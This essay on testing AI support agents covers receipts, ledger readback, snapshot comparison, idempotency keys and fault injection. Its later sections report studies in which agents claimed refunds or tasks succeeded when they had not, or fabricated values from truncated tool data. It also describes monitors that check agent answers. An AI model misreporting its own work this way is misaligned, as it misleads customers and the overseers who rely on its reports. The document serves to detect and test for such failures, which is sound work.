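The printed formula signs only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the number of results or the key facts without invalidating it. The program would detect the change only if it recomputed those values from the original reply, which the signed hash protects. Anyone who adopts the design should sign every field.

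Basu tested the program on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Its lowest rate was 78.4%, for invented web sources. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios. But the six types of error were equally common, so the overall rate should match the average of their published rates, which is only 87%.

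The test was also fairly easy. Basu planted an invented call by inserting a reference to an identifier that didn't exist, which a program can detect with a lookup. An agent at the shop would more likely write "I have refunded your 86 dollars" and cite nothing. The method also relies on models tagging their own claims, which they did in only 85% to 92% of responses. The program treats an untagged response as having no evidence, which is safe but would often cast doubt on true statements.

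An agent can support a false claim with a genuine receipt for a different action, such as citing Monday's refund as evidence for one it promised on Tuesday. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, guard against this by hashing together the exact words of the claim, the passage that supports it, the steps that led to it, and the version of the source. They made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim to another record, and the check caught 1,275. With separate records for the citation and the steps, the check caught only 18% of the moved claims. Adding a shared run identifier raised this only to 23%, so a run identifier is not enough to tie a claim to a call.

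Hu and colleagues assume that the program recording the run is honest, because it computes the hash only after the agent has answered. Maxwell's design relies less on the agent's program. A separate process sits between the harness and the tools, holds the Ed25519 key and signs a receipt for each call. It can also remove the key from the settings it passes to the tool servers, so a compromised tool can't use the key to forge receipts. Each receipt records whether the call succeeded, returned an error, failed validation before it ran, or crashed. Only a successful call can support a claim of success. This rule can flag a true report, since a tool may crash just after the payment service commits the refund.

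Maxwell's program uses a small language model to find claims of completed actions in the agent's reply, then looks for matching receipts. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies. In seven of those 13 replies, the agent had admitted that an attempt failed. Maxwell, who founded the company behind the software, argues that a false alarm leads only to a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. In an operational test, though, a person would have to review each flag, and frequent flags on honest admissions of failure would make false claims look more common than they are.

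Basu and Maxwell both acknowledge that a tool can return false information and still produce a valid receipt. Among the claims that Basu's program rated "fully verified", 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool's own data were wrong. The tools were simulated, so this figure doesn't measure how often a real payment service gives a false reply.

A valid receipt shows that whoever held the key recorded a particular call and reply, but not that the reply was true or that the payment service stored the change. For the refund that the tool acknowledged but the payment service never committed, the receipt would be correctly signed and would match the agent's report.

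## Reading the result back from the system of record

A signed receipt cannot show whether money moved, so the tester has to look in the payment ledger. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the general case for this kind of check, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may return bad data, a program may garble the file in memory, the network may drop a packet or deliver it twice, and either computer may crash halfway. Saltzer and colleagues prefer checking the finished copy to guarding against each problem separately. The receiving computer reads the copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short code derived from the contents) and returns it to the sender. The sender declares the transfer complete only if this matches the checksum of the original.

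The check would be needed even on a perfectly reliable network, because the file can be damaged before it enters the network or after it leaves. Only the programs at the two ends have enough information to guarantee that the transfer worked, a principle known as the end-to-end argument. Protection along the way is still useful because it makes failures and retries rarer.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a failure at MIT, their own institute, where relay computers connected the local networks. The network verified a checksum on each hop between relays, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a relay, and one faulty relay swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them with old listings by hand.

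Delivery confirmations have a similar weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message it delivered, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. At the shop, a reply in the gateway log likewise doesn't show that the payment service acted, but the ledger entry does.

The ledger also helps when the harness crashes. Jarmak describes a worker program that asks a code host to merge a change and dies after the merge but before saving the reply. Its replacement knows only that the step had begun. For a refund, the possibilities look like this:

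| When the harness crashes | What it has saved | Refunds in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending the request | Intention to refund, no reply | None |
| After sending, before the commit | The same | None so far |
| After the commit, before saving the reply | The same | One |
| After saving the reply | Intention and reply | One |

The harness's records are identical in the first three rows. The ledger shows the commit in the third row, but it can't yet distinguish the first two because a request may still be in transit.

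Jarmak demonstrated the problem by killing a simple program after it had requested a merge. On restart, the program requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version saved a record of the intended merge before requesting it. On restart, it found the record unresolved and prompted a person instead of requesting the merge again. That person still has to check the code host to find out whether the merge happened.

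### Choosing the store for each fact

Before reading anything back, the tester decides which store is authoritative for each fact. Jarmak recommends naming one source of truth per fact and treating every other copy as a cache or an index. Otherwise a queue may list a step as ready while a progress file lists it as complete, and nobody knows which to believe. For the shop, the list might start like this:

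| Fact | System of record | Copies that may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Refund issued | Payment ledger | "Refunded" flag on the order, last night's sales report |
| Ticket closed | Support system | Manager's dashboard |
| Customer's current address | Customer database | Address on an old order |

Some tests skip the readback. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents that handle customer accounts, infers account changes from successful tool results instead of inspecting the backend ledger. Like Im's write check, its grader would pass a refund that was acknowledged but never committed.

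### Comparing snapshots

Next, the tester saves the data inside the test boundary before the run and again afterwards. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this method for 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each row in a database table has a unique key, so a program can match the rows in the two snapshots. If $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the tables before and after, and $K_0$ and $K_1$ are their sets of keys, then

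$$\text{added} = K_1 \setminus K_0, \qquad \text{deleted} = K_0 \setminus K_1,$$

$$\text{changed} = \{k \in K_0 \cap K_1 : T_0(k) \neq T_1(k)\}.$$

In the double refund, two new keys appear in the ledger, r-777 and r-778, each with 86 dollars against order 1042.

Pysklo and colleagues require every change to match one of the task's stated expectations or affect only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of a row's last update. Any other change counts as a side effect and reduces the task's score to zero, even if the agent did everything the user asked.

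Many checks are much narrower. The test programs in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested record exists at the end, so an agent that creates it twice still passes. The paper also looked for such extras in the requests to change data from 5,825 runs. This showed the requests and the platform's replies, but not what the platform finally stored. The method did not work for an agent that used a web browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the trace as one that opens a menu. Comparing the whole database, as in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, finds duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects without interpreting clicks.

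Even a full comparison covers only the tables in the snapshot. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications and other internal side effects out of their replicas because the agent can't see them. That suits a benchmark of task completion, but a customer might well see a notification. The tester at the shop should therefore include in the comparison the outgoing messages that a refund can trigger.

Simple mistakes can also spoil the snapshots. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the researchers had to save the final data before the harness deleted the test database. They also found that the harness's query program silently added a limit of 100 rows to any query without one. A ledger of 140 refunds would then appear to contain 100, and the duplicate might be among the missing 40. The researchers now set a large limit explicitly and check that the number of rows stays below it. Their labelling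 program gives no verdict if the final snapshot is missing. It also has a label for runs in which the agent says it refused the task but changed data anyway.

Missing snapshots are common enough to plan for. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) lacked a complete pair of snapshots for 17 of its 1,944 runs, and it recorded those outcomes as unknown instead of guessing them from the rest of the trace.

Comparing two snapshots shows only the net change between them. Suppose the agent changes a customer's address, sends a replacement mug there, and then restores the old address. The comparison shows the new shipment but not the temporary address. To see the temporary change, the tester needs a log of individual writes, which many databases can produce.

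### Reading by a separate path

The tester should read the ledger with credentials that the agent doesn't have. A read-only account is best, since it prevents the check from changing the data. The query should also avoid the agent's tools, their caches and any point where the tester injects faults. Otherwise, the agent and the tester can receive the same wrong answer. For example, if the gateway is set to change every ledger reply to "one refund", a tester who reads through the gateway will also see one refund.

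Running different code on the same saved data is a weaker form of independence. *AgentFaultBench* describes a second scoring program, written by the same team, that agreed with all 1,879 known outcomes. The paper notes that this check can't detect anything the original capture systematically missed. It also describes an earlier test of a separate direct reader on ten cases, but that reader covered only issues and README files and used the same HTTP transport as the rest of the system.

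Complete independence is rarely possible, because every path relies on the same ledger. The tester can at least write down what the paths share. For the shop, a good arrangement would be to directly query the payment service's database from a machine that the agent can't reach.

If a separate account has permission to see only some of the records, its query may return an empty list even when the refund exists. Before each batch of runs, the tester can use that account to look up an old refund that should certainly be there. If it doesn't appear, the tester should fix the lookup before drawing any conclusions about the agent.

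### Attributing each change to a request

The agent may not have issued every refund in the second snapshot. While the agent handles the customer's message, the customer might also phone and get a refund for the same order from an employee. The ledger then contains two refunds, although the agent issued only one.

The easiest solution is to prevent anyone else from writing to the record during the run. Pysklo and colleagues give every run its own section of the database, so parallel runs can't interfere with each other. Where writers have to share a ledger, the agent can have its own account with the payment service, and each entry can carry the gateway's call identifier. A matching timestamp alone is weak evidence that the agent made an entry, because the employee may click "Refund" in the same second that the agent acts.

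Zhang and colleagues use a stricter method in their program, EffectMatch. It runs the agent's command inside a database transaction and leaves the transaction open, so the changes can still be undone. Triggers, small programs that the database runs automatically when data changes, record every write under an identifier for that execution, including writes made by other triggers. Meanwhile, EffectMatch locks the relevant tables to keep other writers out. It then compares the recorded writes with the approved ones and either commits the transaction or cancels it.

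EffectMatch was tested on three database tasks, each run three times with each of three hidden errors: an extra write, a missing row or an altered value. It rejected all 27 faulty runs. A competing rule that inspected only the submitted command accepted them all, because the command itself was unchanged. The faults fell inside the monitored tables, so the result shows that the mechanism works there, but it isn't an estimate of how many errors it would catch in an unfamiliar system. Locking tables would also be less acceptable in a busy shop's database than in an isolated copy.

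*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a two-way comparison that doesn't require control of the transaction. Let $D$ be the multiset of observed changes and $S$ the multiset of actions that the log records as approved and successful. The log passes if

$$\pi(D) = \pi(S),$$

where $\pi$ reduces each item to its operation and target, such as "refund, order 1042". Every change must then have a matching log entry, and every entry must have a matching change. A failure can expose an action that bypassed the gateway, a false log entry, or a refund that went to the wrong order.

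This reduction discards the amount, so a refund of 68 dollars instead of 86 would pass. The tester should compare the amount and the identifiers as well. Without identifiers, a refund issued by an employee could be mistaken for one that the agent requested but the payment service lost.

### Reads that come too early

Many services keep several copies of a database and send most queries to a copy that lags behind the main one. Suppose the agent requests a refund at time zero, and the payment service commits and acknowledges it at 0.4 seconds. The tester reads from a copy that is always 5 seconds behind:

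| Time of the read | Moment the copy reflects | Refunds on order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 seconds before the request | None |
| 3 seconds | 2 seconds before the request | None |
| 5 seconds | The moment of the request | None |
| 7 seconds | 2 seconds after the request | One |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds after the request | One |

The reads at 1 and 10 seconds disagree, although the refund was in the main ledger both times. With a commit at time $c$ and a constant lag $L$, the refund becomes visible at

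$$c + L = 0.4 + 5 = 5.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

Someone who reads only at 1 second would accuse the agent of a false success when its report was true.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses a check that can return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". An empty result at 1 second should count as unknown. The tester can then poll, repeating the query at intervals until a deadline. If the tester reads every 2 seconds, starting at 1 second, the refund appears in the read at 7 seconds.

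The deadline has to allow for the longest plausible delay because lag varies. If the refund is still missing after the deadline, the tester also has to check the queue between the tool and the payment service. A request still waiting there may become a refund or a rejection an hour later, so the outcome remains unknown. If the queue is empty and the copy has had time to catch up, the tester can conclude that no refund took place.

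Polling should continue after the refund appears, because a second one may follow. In the run with the lost acknowledgement, the harness might time out after 30 seconds, and the retry might commit at 30.4 seconds. The copy would show the second refund at 35.4 seconds. A program that stopped polling at 7 seconds would find only one refund and pass the run. The tester has to wait until the agent has finished and no requests are outstanding, and then allow for the lag. Stopping the agent isn't enough because, as Jarmak points out, a request from a process that has lost its authority can still be travelling through the network.

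Version numbers can show whether a copy of the database is current enough to check. Many databases number their commits, and a copy can report the last one it has applied. Once all requests have ended, the tester reads the current number from the main database, say 5,020. When the copy reports 5,020 or more, it includes every change up to that point. If the main database can handle the extra query, reading from it directly is simpler.

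Version numbers on individual records help to detect changes made by something other than the agent. If an order's record goes from version 7 to version 9 during a run in which the agent changed it once, something else changed it too. Comparing snapshots from before and after the run might not reveal this, for example if the other change restored an old value.

### Making a repeated request take effect once

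An idempotency key works only if it has the right scope. Jarmak explains that it should identify the refund the agent intends, not the attempt to send it. A new key for every attempt is too narrow, while a key based only on the customer is too broad, because it merges two refunds owed to the same customer.

Computing the key from the request's content has similar problems. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine the agent's identifier, the kind of action, its content and a time interval. With one-minute intervals, a call at 59 seconds and its retry at 61 seconds get different keys, and two legitimate, identical refunds within the same minute get the same key. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a server that hashes the sender's identifier and the exact bytes of each request, and suppresses repeats within 30 seconds. According to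 the paper, this misses a repeat that has the same meaning but different bytes, such as one with its fields in another order. A retry after a 30-second timeout could also arrive too late to match.

It is safer for the harness to create a key when the agent first asks for the refund and to save it before sending anything. The payment service also has to check whether the key has been used and record it in one indivisible step. If two copies of the request arrive together and the service checks both before recording either, it pays twice. The service must also keep old keys for as long as a retry might arrive.

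The tester can check all this in the isolated copy by sending a refund twice in a row, using the same key for both requests, then sending another refund twice at the same moment, again with the same key for both. Each pair should leave one entry in the ledger. Two equal refunds with different keys should leave two entries. If only one appears, the service is suppressing legitimate payments.

A repeated call doesn't always do harm: repeating a payment costs money, but closing a ticket that is already closed changes little. Zhang and colleagues duplicated a write in 36 runs of shopping, support and travel tasks, and only nine ended in the wrong state. A simpler safeguard, which discarded a run's changes whenever a tool returned an error, kept the changes from all nine of those runs and discarded them from 12 of the 27 correct runs. Counting calls or errors would therefore have misjudged many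 of these runs, and only checking the final state could sort them correctly.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested whether a program around the agent's tools could prevent duplicates by checking the stored state before each retry. Using the model Gemini Flash-Lite, they simulated two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, and injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% for customer activation and from 76% to 20% for invoice recording.

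The paper calls the reduction significant in every setting, but two of its six comparisons narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold, with only 25 runs per group. Some duplicates also remained, so checking first isn't a complete solution. In the timing example, a program that reads the lagging copy at 1 second and accepts "none" as correct will send a second refund. A key that the payment service honours would still prevent the second payment.

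In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded in 72%, and agents that retried without checking succeeded in 58%. The first two figures are too close to rank those methods, but checking appears to have helped more than retrying.

### Why the agent's own readback isn't enough

A program that checks the ledger before retrying is part of the system under test, even though the language model doesn't run the check. The agent can also decide to check. In one task that Pysklo and colleagues describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a shared hub. With the right documentation, it created the hub, added the files, and listed the hub's contents to verify them. Without documentation, it got empty replies from the wrong tool and claimed success anyway.

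Such checks are useful because they let the agent correct a failed refund before it writes to the customer. The tester's readback usually comes too late for that. It also shouldn't reach the agent during the run, or the test will measure how well the agent works with the tester's help.

But the tester also has to verify the agent's readback. The agent chooses which record to query, so an agent that refunded order 1024 by mistake may look up order 1024 and find what it expects. It may read too early, or read through a tool that returns the same cached or faulty answer as before. Even after a correct readback, it may issue another refund. It may also never have checked the record, like the flight-booking agent that Baek and colleagues observed.

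Zhang and colleagues therefore don't let the agent report the observed changes or write the expected ones. A tester can credit the agent for checking its work and still use a separate query to decide whether the agent passed.

### When no record settles the question

Some effects have no single system of record. The shop's mail server can show that it passed the confirmation email to the customer's mail provider, but not whether the email landed in her inbox or whether she read it. A replacement parcel leaves an entry in the warehouse system and several scans at the carrier, but none of these proves that the customer has the mug.

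Saltzer and colleagues warn that the end points depend on the application. In a live phone call, one speaker can ask the other to repeat a garbled word, so the network need not deliver every sound perfectly. Someone listening to a recorded message can't do that, so accuracy matters more. A tester likewise has to choose an end point that fits the claim being tested. To check that the agent sent a confirmation, the tester needs the mail server's record, and to check that the customer received it, the tester has to look in her mailbox. In the isolated copy, the tester can use a test mailbox and count the messages that arrive. For the parcel, it is more honest to test whether the agent created the correct shipping order and make no claim about delivery.

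Other records exist but belong to someone else. The shop can read the payment service's ledger but not the customer's bank records. Zhang and colleagues distinguish databases, where their program can inspect a change before it becomes permanent, from outside services, where it may have only the evidence available afterwards. If that evidence is incomplete, the program records the outcome as indeterminate and blocks any work that depends on it. They note that reading a remote record establishes its current state, but not that this execution caused that state or that nothing else changed.

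A system of record can also be wrong, even though the shop treats it as authoritative so that people have one place to settle disputes. An order may be marked as delivered when the parcel went to a neighbour. The agent can then apply the returns policy correctly to a false delivery date, and every comparison with the database will pass.

A faulty payment service might also write 86 dollars in its ledger but send 68 to the bank. Repeating the query won't reveal the error, even through an independent path, because every reader gets the same ledger entry. Saltzer and colleagues mention that banks run high-level audits, which catch withdrawals from the wrong account as well as errors in the underlying data system. The shop can run a small version of this check by refunding a few purchases to its own test card in production and comparing the ledger with the card statement.

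## Choosing and injecting faults

Suppose two support agents each refund $86 on order 1042. One checks the payment ledger before writing to the customer, and the other trusts the tool's reply. As long as the payment service works, both runs end with one ledger entry and a true message, so a test of the outcome gives both agents the same score. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run in tau2-bench in which the agent cancelled a reservation and got full marks, although it had skipped the required step of fetching the reservation again to confirm the change.

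A gateway log would show which of the two agents queried the ledger, but not what that agent would have done if the refund had been missing. The agent might have read the empty result and still told the customer that her money was on its way. To find out, the tester has to make the refund fail.

Engineers injected faults into systems long before language models. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, traces the method to research on dependable computing, the study of how far people can rely on computer systems. That research distinguishes the injected fault from its activation and from what the experimenter then observes, which matters because an injected fault may never take effect. Chaos engineering applies controlled disruptions to running services. Xu also cites studies of production failures as a reason to test error-handling code. Engineers can read that code in ordinary software,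 but reading code won't reveal how an agent will respond to an error, because the response depends on the model's output at the time.

### A starting list of faults

A loud fault returns an explicit error, while a quiet fault returns a well-formed but wrong result. These seven would make a reasonable first set for the shop:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Real failure it imitates | Sensible response |
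|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a lookup | No reply in time | Overloaded server | Retry a few times, then report the problem |
| Refusal of access | "Permission denied" | Expired or revoked permission | Use a permitted alternative or report the problem |
| Renamed field | An error rejecting `amount` | Software update with outdated documentation | Correct the request |
| Truncated data | Half of the order history, no error | Size limit in the network or a tool | Notice the gap and fetch the rest |
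| Stale value | Yesterday's order status | Old cache or lagging database copy | Check the date and read a current source |
| Acknowledged write, not stored | "Refund processed" | Queued request that the payment service later rejects | Check the ledger before telling the customer |
| Stored write, lost acknowledgement | A timeout | Connection that drops after the commit | Retry with the same idempotency key, or check the ledger |

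Published accounts describe several of these failures. *Resilient Write* (2026) attributes truncated writes to transport limits, shell buffer size and model context overflow, and reports a real incident in which a coding agent met these and other write failures within twenty minutes. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building agents, includes both lagging reads and timeouts after a commit among its defects. The benchmark leaves the published documentation unchanged, so developers have to discover the defects by testing.

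The right response depends on the fault. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared a program that chose its remedy by the type of failure with one that always retried and one that always made a new plan. With a single recovery attempt, the first program completed 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for the one that always retried and 88.2% for the one that always made a new plan. This main comparison used scripted tools and predefined failure types, so it supports matching the remedy to the fault, but the size of the gain could differ in a live service.

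The shop can add to the list from its own incident reports and its suppliers' documentation. *AgentFaultBench* took its error types from the documentation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. That documentation describes refusals, rate limits and temporary overload, but it gives no basis for the timing or frequency of the injected errors. Without knowing how often each fault occurs in practice, the tester can't conclude that an agent that handles 80% of injected faults correctly will handle 80% of real ones.

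### The two refund faults

The injector simulates a refund that the tool acknowledges but the payment service never stores by blocking the request and returning "refund processed". A good agent checks the ledger before writing to the customer. If it finds no refund, it waits in case the record is delayed, then checks again. If the refund is still missing, it repeats the request with the original idempotency key or hands the case to a person, and tells the customer only that the refund is not yet confirmed.

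This test is fair only if the agent can read the ledger. Otherwise it can't tell a false acknowledgement from a true one, and would fail because of its tools. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) ran three models against tools that sometimes reported the wrong outcome. Giving the models a way to verify the result reduced false final claims by 27.8 percentage points, though the benefit differed strongly between models.

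To simulate a lost acknowledgement, the injector forwards the agent's refund request, lets the payment service commit the refund, discards the reply and returns a timeout. A good agent either repeats the request with the same idempotency key or finds the refund in the ledger and stops.

Strong models usually avoid repeating an action after a lost acknowledgement if the ledger is up to date. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, injected faults into six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and graded 25,930 runs against a record of committed changes. In the main experiment, every task asked the agent to do each action exactly once. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, while two weaker models did so in 18%. But when the write committed 90 seconds after it was sent, the same six strong models produced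 duplicates in 56% of runs because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

These percentages don't apply to the shop, because the refund tool in Li's simulation ignores repeated refunds, so the duplicates came from other actions, such as emails and support tickets. The shop still has the same underlying problem, and Li proves that checking alone can't solve it.

Suppose the service accepts no keys, and compare two cases. In one, the request has vanished. In the other, it will commit after a delay $\delta$. Until the commit becomes visible, every query returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must send the request again by some time $T$. If the ledger copy lags by $\lambda$ and

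$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

the agent has seen nothing to tell the cases apart by the time it resends, so it resends in the second case too and the customer gets two refunds. If the payment service guarantees a maximum delay $\Delta$, the agent can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and then check. With a key that the service honours, it doesn't need to wait, because the late request and the retry count as one.

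Li also measured the effect of waiting when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. A program that assumed a one-hour limit on delays before checking and resending completed every action exactly once in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes on average. When every write accepted a key and a program attached the keys automatically, the success rate was 94% and the time fell to 1.5 minutes. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe the remaining risk of duplicates without keys as a small window, but its size depends on how late a request can commit.

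A retry can also succeed by luck. If the first request never reached the payment service, an agent that retries without checking still leaves exactly one refund in the ledger. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore replays each recovery choice in every situation consistent with what the agent could see. The shop's tester can do this on a small scale by running the timeout twice, once with the request blocked and once with the refund stored. The agent should leave exactly one refund each time.

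An agent can avoid issuing a second refund without establishing whether the first went through. To test a program that carries out agents' tool calls, Xu used saved model outputs and triggered crashes after the action had taken effect. When Xu disabled the step that consults the target system after a crash, the program made no duplicates, but it left the outcome unresolved in all 100 crash cases with a known result. A refund test should therefore score the number of refunds separately from what the agent tells the customer.

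### Setting up the injector

The tester first chooses which call should fail. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, specify a tool and, where needed, some text in its arguments, and the fault fires on the first matching call. At the shop, that could be the first `issue_refund` call for order 1042. A fault set for a fixed time, such as 30 seconds into the run, would disrupt a lookup if the agent is slow and the refund if it is fast. Li adds a precaution for malformed requests that the service would have rejected anyway. The agent gets the real error, and the injector saves the fault for the next matching call.

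Next, the tester decides what happens on a retry. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a retry after a timeout, network error or locked database succeeds half the time, while refusals, missing files and corrupted data persist, so only the first group is worth retrying. *AgentFaultBench* also withdraws a permission after the agent has made one change, so the agent can't complete the task and can at best report the problem. If the outcome is random, the tester should save the random seed so that someone else can repeat the run.

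The injector should alter only what the tester intends. In both refund faults, ledger queries should work normally, because the agent can't discover a missing refund if the injector also falsifies the query results. Forged check results are worth testing as a separate fault, which *AgentFaultBench* includes. The tester should also look for software that retries requests without the agent's knowledge. When Li added automatic retries like those in many network libraries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The tester can compare the gateway log with the harness log to see whether the agent or a library sent the second refund request.

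The agent must not see the injector's records. In *AgentFaultBench*, the program that executes calls records what actually ran, and the agent receives only the altered response. Li keeps the fault plan in a separate program. Whether or not the write committed, the error messages are identical, byte for byte, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount. To check for leaks, Li compared the models' first action after each timeout. It matched in 87% of pairs that differed only in whether the write had committed, and in 82% of repeated runs of the same case, so the models apparently couldn't tell whether the write had committed.

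Error messages should also look real, because an agent that read "simulated failure" would know it was in a test. To simulate a locked database, Kaynar and colleagues return the message that the database software would produce. To simulate denied access, they remove the permissions from a file and let the operating system return the error.

Before testing any model, the tester should run the injector with scripted agents whose behaviour is known. Li wrote 31 such tests. A script that always retried made duplicates only where the first write had committed, one that checked first made them only when the commit came late, and one that reused its key never made any. For the shop, three short scripts should leave these numbers of refunds in the ledger:

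| Script | No fault | Timeout, request blocked | Timeout, refund stored | False acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Retries after a timeout with a new key | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks the ledger and retries if it is empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table applies when the fault affects only the first request and the ledger shows commits immediately. If the second script leaves one refund in the third column, the injector may have blocked the request instead of discarding the reply. Wang also tested the scoring rules on cases with known violations and cases without any. A rule that can't detect duplicates would give a count of zero even if there were some.

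The injector should record each fault as it injects it during the test. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two platforms. For 500 trials on each platform, Xu couldn't confirm afterwards whether the planned loss or delay of a response had occurred. Xu left those results as unknown and ran a new set of trials in which the injector logged every fault. On Linux, the log confirmed the fault in all 500 new trials. Each of the three simpler configurations repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full system, which used idempotency keys and a check after failures, never repeated it.

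Runs in which the fault never fired shouldn't count as successful recoveries, but excluding them can also distort a comparison. For example, an agent that carelessly skips the order lookup never encounters a fault injected there, so excluding its runs hides the carelessness. It is better to report the number of runs planned, the number in which the fault fired and the number in which the fault changed anything, with the results for each group.

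Finally, the tester has to limit the harm and restore the system. Faults in writes belong in the isolated copy with invented customers, and a cap on total refunds at the payment service would limit the damage from a runaway retry loop. Li lets all outstanding requests finish before a run ends. Otherwise, a delayed refund could appear in the next run's ledger. The tester then switches off the injector, restores any permissions it removed and resets the data. Kaynar and colleagues simplify the cleanup by creating a new folder and database for every run.

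### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a testbed called RetryRealistic to study how agents behave when tools fail. The agents had eight tools for reading and writing real files, querying databases, running commands and fetching data from a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks took several steps, had a known answer and offered an alternative route if the chosen call failed. Each of four models did every task three times under each fault that applied to the task, making 2,100 faulted runs.

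Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the known ones. An answer counted as correct, as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, or as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result. The researchers chose these broad categories because judges agreed on how to apply them. Two other models agreed on 94% of runs when using the three categories, but on only 67% when sorting runs into more detailed types of behaviour.

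| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A pass rate alone would hide this difference. The results by fault, for all four models together, were as follows:

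| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
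| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run with truncated data, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Its arithmetic was right and no tool had returned an error, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. The evidence for this general claim is fairly weak. The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else. Excluding truncated data, fabrication rates range from 6% to 16% across faults, a narrower range than across models.

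A more direct experiment supports the narrower claim that misleading data cause fabrication. The researchers kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. For the smallest model, however, the rates were close, at 37% with partial data and 33% with a refusal.

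When a tool's fault visibly persisted, agents that retried the call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the data were truncated or malformed, agents retried at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds on them. Retrying wouldn't have repaired the data in these tests because the fault persisted, so the agent needed to notice the problem and find another source.

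Removing the models' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the share of correct answers. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall. It did not help with truncated data, where the rate was 40%, since an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows can't recognize that the instruction applies.

The researchers also tested a monitor that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error had appeared, the monitor could advise the agent after each step. When the agent submitted an answer, a program checked whether its main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. The model then judged only whether the answer addressed the question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version had asked the model whether an answer was fabricated.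 Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

With the final version, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the run. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor helped less with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error appeared. The program's checks didn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. A readback from the complete table would have shown that the total was wrong.

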